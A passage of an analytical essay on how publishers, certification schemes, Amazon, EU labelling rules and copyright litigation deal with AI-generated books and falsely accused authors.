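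The argument holds for the mere existence of drafts, but an editor can learn more from comparing them than it suggests. With the author's permission, a publisher could scan every version. If chapter 12 looks human in the third draft and AI-generated in the eighth, the publisher can ask what happened in between. A freelance editor may have used a chatbot. In Friedman's own example, Éditions du Boréal dropped Orélien after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his novel. If drafts can count against an author, clean ones should count at least a little in an author's favour. Comparing drafts helps less when every version gets the same high score, because a model may have written the first draft, or the detector may be misclassifying the author's style.

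Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, recommends keeping an audit trail and estimates that a basic one takes 20 minutes. Illingworth argues that the trail would also protect writers who use AI honestly, since it shows what they used it for. McKean thinks most writers don't need to do anything extra, because a computer already records time stamps and versions. But not every program keeps a full history, so turning on version history before starting a book is an easy precaution.

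A publisher can use an author's earlier writing to resolve doubts that drafts can't. *A Sociolinguistic Approach to AI Detectors* proposes first comparing a suspect text with the author's known work, then testing it for AI only if the styles don't match. This might have protected the autistic student whose own style triggered the software twice. For a novelist, stories written before 2022 would be the best comparison.

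HEPI recommends giving real weight to people's ability to talk through their own work. An editor should ask about sentences as well as plot, for example why the author cut a paragraph in the fourth draft, because someone who told a model what should happen in each chapter could also discuss the plot. The author should be allowed to answer in writing. Otherwise the publisher may reward quick, confident speech, which would be unfair to many autistic writers and to anyone working in a second language.

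### Time, deceivers and refusals

Small presses may not have time for all this. Scholastica, a company that sells journal software, advises small publishers to rely on educating authors and on checklists because detectors raise too many false flags, though the best ones no longer do. A press that scans only the books it wants to buy, say 12 novels a year, would pay about $480 at Pangram's price, and an editor could read 60 flagged windows of 300 words in little more than an hour. A hearing takes longer, but few books should need one. A press too small to have an independent decision-maker could ask an editor at another small press and return the favour.

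A press that relies on trust, as Coach House does, still needs rules for hearing authors, because readers can scan its books after publication.

A more serious objection is that a patient publisher will let deceivers through. Jane Friedman argues in *IMHO Writing Publishing Awards Have Difficult Decisions to Make Regarding AI* that writers who see no enforcement will use AI when it suits them, then insist that the work is human and that nobody can prove otherwise. A hearing would clear some of them. Suppose 80 of 100 flagged authors broke the rules, and a hearing clears 40 of them along with 18 of the 20 honest authors. Holding the hearing is then better than cancelling all 100 books if a wrong cancellation is more than about 2.2 times (40/18) as bad as letting a deceiver through.

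The publisher can improve on that by scanning before it makes an offer and by having the author sign a checklist on AI use with the contract. If an author ticks "no AI-generated text" and a transcript later shows that a chatbot wrote a chapter, the publisher can prove that the author made a false statement, which is much better evidence than a detector score.

Some people in publishing, including McKean, refuse to scan at all. According to The New Publishing Standard, Hachette's chief executive, David Shelley, has opposed scanning submissions because it would change the atmosphere between authors and publishers. The site gives the hypothetical example of a detector wrongly flagging a book like *The Cuckoo's Calling*, which J. K. Rowling wrote under the name Robert Galbraith. Rowling would have the money and audience to fight a public accusation, but a debut author would not, which is a good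 reason to keep every inquiry private.

Other agents are more relaxed. One compared detection to spellcheck at a conference in New York, Jane Friedman reports. She expects the scandals to end fairly soon, because publishers had acquired most of the books involved in 2026 before detectors came into wide use. Refusing to scan is defensible for an agent who knows a client's work well, but it leaves the first scan to a publisher or a stranger on X. Before sending the book out, an agent can at least ask each publisher which detector it uses and whether the author will see the report.

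## Can certification, disclosure or copyright law protect authors instead?

Even a fair hearing begins with suspicion of one author. Certification, by contrast, lets writers vouch for their own work before anyone doubts it. Disclosure rules require people who use AI to say so, and copyright cases target the companies that trained the models.

### The Human Authored mark

The Authors Guild opened its certification scheme to members in January 2025 and to anyone with a book published in the United States in March 2026. Members pay nothing and other authors pay $10 a title, according to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Certification*. Non-members must also prove their identity through an outside company. Every author signs a licence agreement for each title, promising that people wrote it. The author then gets a logo for the cover and a registration number that anyone can look up in a public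 database. The Guild doesn't read the book or run it through a detector.

The promise covers only the text. AI may supply no more than a "de minimis" (trifling) amount of it, such as grammar corrections, but the Authors Guild allows authors to use AI for research, brainstorming, outlining and making an index. A novelist who had a model plan every chapter and then wrote the prose alone could therefore use the mark. For a full AI edit, the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim co-authorship.

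In Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*, James Folta calls these exceptions disappointing and wants the Guild to adopt a stricter rule. But such a rule would be harder to enforce, because a plan made with a chatbot leaves no AI wording in the finished book.

The Society of Authors launched a British version of the mark at the London Book Fair on 10 March 2026, according to Travel Between the Pages' *Human Authored* (2026). Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* explains that British authors sign a similar declaration and may also use AI for brainstorming and research. The service is free, and the society said it was needed because there is no government rule on labelling AI work, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026).

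The American scheme relies on trademark law. Its logo is a certification mark, a type of trademark that shows a product meets a standard, as the Energy Star label does for appliances. Anyone who uses the logo without a licence infringes the trademark, and an author who signs a false promise also breaks a contract and may be liable for consumer fraud. The Guild asks authors and readers to report misuse, and can send legal demands or ask retailers to remove a book.

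### Is a promise worth anything?

Friedman objects that certification "without some kind of independent verification is not meaningful". The worry is less about scammers than about established authors who are not entirely honest about their AI use. After talking to small presses that run Pangram on their contracted authors' work, Friedman guessed that the share of works containing some AI text was approaching 25 to 50%, particularly in nonfiction.

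Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that certifiers often enforce their rules through contracts instead of testing. She argued that few authors would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a logo that nobody requires them to use. According to the Guild's FAQ, publishers rely on the same kind of contractual promise when they sign a book. The Guild may adopt a detector if it finds one accurate enough.

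Whether the logo tells readers anything depends on whether false use costs more than it gains. Let *v* be the amount the logo adds to a book's earnings, *c* the fee, *q* the chance that the Guild catches a false claim and *L* the loss to an author it catches. An honest author profits from certifying if *v* is greater than *c*. An author with AI text profits from lying if *v* is greater than *c* + *q* × *L*. If money is the only motive, honest authors will certify and dishonest ones won't when

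*c* < *v* < *c* + (*q* × *L*)

Suppose the logo adds $200 to a book's earnings and costs $10. Lying then loses money on average if the chance of being caught (*q*) times the loss from being caught (*L*) is more than $190. If getting caught costs $100,000, the Guild has to catch about one liar in 500. If the only penalty is losing a listing that would have earned $500 more, the Guild has to catch more than 38% of them.

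The larger loss is a real threat to a novelist with a reputation and savings, but less of a threat to someone who publishes under pen names from another country, since Rasenberger estimates that any lawsuit would cost the Guild at least six figures. The scheme limits that kind of abuse by checking identities and allowing only ten new titles a year without special permission. A producer like "Coral Hart", with 370 novels in under two years, could certify only a small fraction of them.

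Catching authors who lie is harder. The Guild would have to prove that a model wrote the text, and a detector's flag alone is no better proof for the Guild than for a publisher. Authors would also have more reason to lie if readers came to value the logo, so a logo worth $2,000 a book would need much stricter policing than one worth $200.

So far there is little sign that readers will pay for it. Friedman knows of no study showing that certified books sell better, and readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment offered almost the same amount whether or not they knew AI had written the story. If *v* is close to zero, authors certify for other reasons. Rasenberger says the Guild created the mark because members wanted a way to stand behind their work. Friedman's own copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction through Kindle Unlimited, would value a reliable way to tell which books people wrote.

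Another of Friedman's correspondents asked whether shoppers would assume that books without the mark were AI-generated. At present they have no reason to, because so few books carry it. By March 2026, about 3,000 authors had certified some 5,000 titles, while Amazon was adding more than 300,000 ebooks a month. If half of all new books are human-written, and 2% of those carry the mark compared with 0.2% of AI books, then a book with the mark is 91% likely to be human-written. A book without it is 49.5% likely to be, almost the same as the 50% for all new books. But if 90% of human-written books and 5% of AI books carried the mark, a book without it would be only about 10% likely to be human-written. Certification would then be effectively compulsory, and honest writers who hadn't registered would come under suspicion.

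### Certificates that use detectors

Other schemes check the text. Verify My Writing runs it through Pangram and offers a seal to work that scores at least 95 out of 100 for human authorship, according to Friedman. The Australian scheme ProudlyHuman also relies on detectors, and sends unclear cases to a human reviewer. The Reuters Institute reports that ProudlyHuman also compares the published book with the version it tested, and that its agreements with detector companies require them to keep manuscripts confidential and not use them to train AI.

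Such a check makes lying riskier, but the certificate is only as reliable as the detector. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, created 588 AI samples to exploit Pangram's weaknesses, such as rhyme, repetition and archaic language. Pangram labelled 86% of them human. Someone who knew those weaknesses could buy a certificate for AI text, although few novels could sustain rhyme or archaic language for 300 pages.

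A wrong result does less damage in certification than after a public accusation, because the author chooses when to have the text checked and hears the result privately. ProudlyHuman tells unsuccessful applicants only that it couldn't confirm human authorship, and they can appeal. An author could also use certification to see how a text might fare in a publisher's check, provided the detectors were the same.

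Other competing labels include the No AI Movement's free declaration and its paid, audited certificate, and Books by People's certification of titles through their publishers. The Reuters Institute warns that so many labels with different rules may confuse readers. A logo based on a promise also looks much like one based on a detector.

### What Amazon knows and readers don't

Amazon has required authors who publish through KDP to report AI-generated text since 6 September 2023, according to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. The rule also covers images and translations, and Amazon asks again when an author edits and republishes an older book. It doesn't share the answers with customers, though the Guild has tried to persuade it to.

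Authors rarely tell readers when a book contains AI text. None of the 14,419 books in the sales study by Chakrabarty and colleagues disclosed whether it did, though Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text in about 2,900 of them. Some of those authors may have declared the AI text to Amazon. Others may have had nothing to declare, because the researchers also counted text that a model had only polished, which Amazon classes as AI-assisted and does not require authors to declare. Only Amazon can compare the declarations with the books.

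Authors who use AI have little to gain by telling readers, since readers tend to rate writing lower once they learn that AI produced it. A disclosure rule therefore disadvantages honest AI users but not those who keep quiet, whereas certification rewards honest human authors, if it rewards anyone. If Amazon published authors' AI declarations, readers could use them, but authors would have a stronger reason to lie, so keeping them private probably makes them more truthful.

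The same difficulty would arise if Amazon used the declarations to protect writers' pay. For example, it could pay declared AI books from a separate Kindle+ fund, so that pages read in them no longer reduced human authors' shares. Every author with an AI novel would then lose money by declaring it. Amazon has the full text of every book it sells and could check the declarations with a detector, but wrongly flagged authors would need a way to appeal.

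### The European Union's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It puts separate duties on "providers", which develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them professionally. A self-published author who regularly earns money from AI-generated books would probably count as a deployer under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

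Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives AI-generated fantasy novels as an example of text that needs no label. Other fiction is presumably exempt for the same reason, so the many AI romances and thrillers that concern novelists can be published in Europe without any notice to readers.

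The labelling requirement can cover nonfiction. The Commission's example is an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that nobody competent has reviewed. A diet guide for people with a particular illness would probably need a label too, since the guidelines include a similar article on a lifestyle website.

The duty doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if someone has a model make substantive changes after the editor signs off. A trade publisher could meet these conditions for a popular science book even if a model had drafted the entire text. The publisher wouldn't have to tell readers that a model wrote it, because this part of the law is meant to protect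 them from unchecked information.

Providers must mark their systems' output, including text, in a form that software can detect, which could matter more for novels. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), systems that were on the European market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Editors with access to the checking tools could then look for a watermark as well as run a detector. But the duty does not cover assistance with standard editing, and paraphrasing can remove a mark.

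Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though national authorities can take a small business's size into account. If an author denied using AI, an authority would have to show that a model produced the text before it could enforce the labelling duty. Disclosure rules do, however, give an author's false statement legal consequences.

### Dilution in the courts

AI companies copied large numbers of books to train their models, mostly without permission. In the United States this is lawful if it counts as fair use, which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Copying is more likely to be fair use if its purpose is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work.

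A pirated edition harms a novel's market because people read it instead of buying the book. Under the broader dilution argument, a model trained on thrillers harms thriller writers by flooding the market with new thrillers, even if none of them copies a sentence.

Two federal judges in California disagreed about this argument in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup rejected the idea that copyright law recognises competition from books that copy nothing as a harm, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. Days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called dilution potentially the strongest argument against AI training. He still ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had "failed to develop a record in support of the right" argument, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for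 Authors' Revenge*. Winters and Mechling (2025) report that any meaningful evidence of dilution would have allowed their case to continue.

The US Copyright Office reported in May 2025 that some AI training could be fair use and some could not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The Office thinks courts should consider how widespread AI use might erode the incentive to write, even before the harm is complete, as The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split* explains. Courts can consider the report but don't have to follow it.

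The best argument for dilution is that copyright exists to make writing worth the effort. If copying books to build a model removes that incentive, it seems arbitrary to ignore the loss because the model's books use different words. The best argument against it is that copyright has never protected authors from competition. Someone who learned the craft from Agatha Christie and wrote a hundred original detective novels would owe her estate nothing.

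Supporters of the dilution theory reply that no person could write a hundred thousand works. Kang (2026), writing for Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, argues in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that a rule made for AI would not stay limited to AI. It might one day count against a parody or a study guide that helped others to compete.

Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls dilution a speculative collective harm that individual rights are poorly suited to address. The sales study found that revenue per book fell among human-written novels in most genres, but a novelist in court has to connect that fall to one company's copying. That is difficult because a model trained without that novelist's books could probably have produced much the same flood of novels. Authors can answer that courts also ask what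 would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and that a model trained without any novels might write poor ones.

### The rulings of 2026

No appeals court has yet decided whether dilution counts. The *Kadrey* authors wanted to appeal at once, but on 8 July 2026 the judge told them to wait until the question could be appealed together with related cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

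On 29 September, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database Westlaw to develop a rival search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that this was the first American appeals court to consider whether training AI on copyrighted material can be fair use. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, presents the ruling as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did a disservice to fair use.

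The ruling gives novelists only limited help. Before the decision, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool generated no text, the copied summaries involved little creativity and the two companies competed directly. Novelists' claims are stronger on creativity, because copyright protects fiction more fully than summaries of legal rulings, but weaker on direct competition. The decision also doesn't bind courts in New York or California, where the main cases over books are pending.

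The New York case may come closest to answering the question. On 4 September, the Authors Guild (2026) and authors including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R. R. Martin asked the court to rule against OpenAI and Microsoft without a trial. They describe OpenAI's models as an "existential threat" to authors and publishers, and cite the large number of AI-generated books. They also quote an OpenAI employee whose "research mission" was to have the models write the last two books of Martin's unfinished series. Those books would compete with Martin's work much more directly than an unrelated fantasy novel would.

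Microsoft (2026) argues in its own motion that the authors struggled to substantiate the harms they fear. Sag reports that the US Department of Justice told the court on 1 September that training is highly transformative and should generally be fair use, and that any infringing output should be dealt with separately. As of 24 November, both sides had filed all their arguments but the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

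### Settlement money and licences

The largest payment so far, Anthropic's settlement, was not based on dilution. Alsup found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, and *Training on Trial* (2026) traces the settlement to that finding. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

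Nearly half a million books were eligible, so the payment comes to about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. An author who splits that equally with a publisher gets about $1,500, three-quarters of the median American author's book income for 2022. But a book could qualify only if Anthropic had taken it from a pirate library and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Many self-published novelists never register their copyrights, though they face the most competition from AI text.

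The law firm McDermott Will & Emery concludes that AI companies should get their training texts lawfully. Under Alsup's ruling, they can do so by buying one copy of each book and scanning it. The author would earn $2.80 from a $28 hardcover at the usual royalty rate.

Authors would earn more than that from licences, but their right to charge for them is in dispute. Authors say that unlicensed training costs them licence fees, but this argument is circular, because they lose those fees only if the law entitles them to charge. Sag argues that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses, and that licensing everything on the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its own submission that robust licensing markets for training already exist. Books are probably easier to license than web pages, because most have a known author or publisher.

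The trial judge in the Westlaw case counted lost opportunities to license training data as a harm, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Mills reads the appeal ruling to mean that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If other courts adopt that reading, authors could win without proving dilution.

Even if authors won everything they want on licences, the number of AI books might not change. An AI company would pay for the books it trains on, usually once, while people who publish AI books in bulk on Amazon would pay only to use the finished model. Suppose a novel costs $5 to generate and licence fees raise that to $7.50. A novel that earns $50 would still be worth publishing. People who use open models they have already downloaded would pay nothing extra. Anthropic's settlement left its chatbots on sale.

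The money also goes to the people whose books a company copied, whether or not they lost sales. An estate could collect a fee for a novel whose sales haven't fallen, while a new writer whose romances sink in Amazon's rankings gets nothing because no company trained on her books. Licensing might even help AI text compete with human authors, since readers preferred AI passages after researchers had fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works.

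Some remedies would reduce the supply of AI-generated books. A court could order a company to withdraw a model, but this would be drastic, because the same model also writes software and answers medical questions. A licence could require a fee for every book generated, but the company would have to know which of its users' requests end up as books for sale.

### Who has to prove what

| Measure | Who has to prove what | Authors' lost income | Deceived readers | False accusation |
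|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by publishers | The publisher, in principle, but suspected authors often have to prove their innocence | Little effect on self-published AI books | Some protection for trade books | Causes some |
| Human Authored mark | The Guild, if it accuses an author of a false promise | Helps only if buyers pay for the mark | Helps those who look for it | No defence beyond the author's word |
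| Amazon's private declaration | Amazon, if it doubts an answer | No direct effect | None, because readers don't see it | None |
| EU labelling duty | The authority, if an author denies using AI | Little, because novels are exempt | Covers some unreviewed nonfiction | Possible if an authority relies on a detector |
| Copyright cases | The AI company must justify its copying, but authors need evidence of harm | Can pay authors whose books were copied | None | None |

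Fair use is a defence, so in a copyright case the AI company has to prove it, and the company can better afford to do so than the authors suing it. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* still lost because they brought too little evidence of harm to answer Meta's. But authors in copyright cases start from a better position than Falade or Mertens did when their agents asked them to account for their manuscripts.

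None of these measures does much for an author who faces a false accusation. A certificate based on a promise gives a suspicious editor only the denial they already have, and it exposes the author to a claim from the Guild. That risk matters if someone else put AI wording into the book, as Mia Ballard says happened with *Shy Girl*. Rasenberger says the liability falls on an author who "knows" that a book contains AI-generated text, but the Guild's FAQ doesn't mention that condition. An author who hires a freelance editor would be wise to get the same promise from the editor in writing before making it to the Guild.
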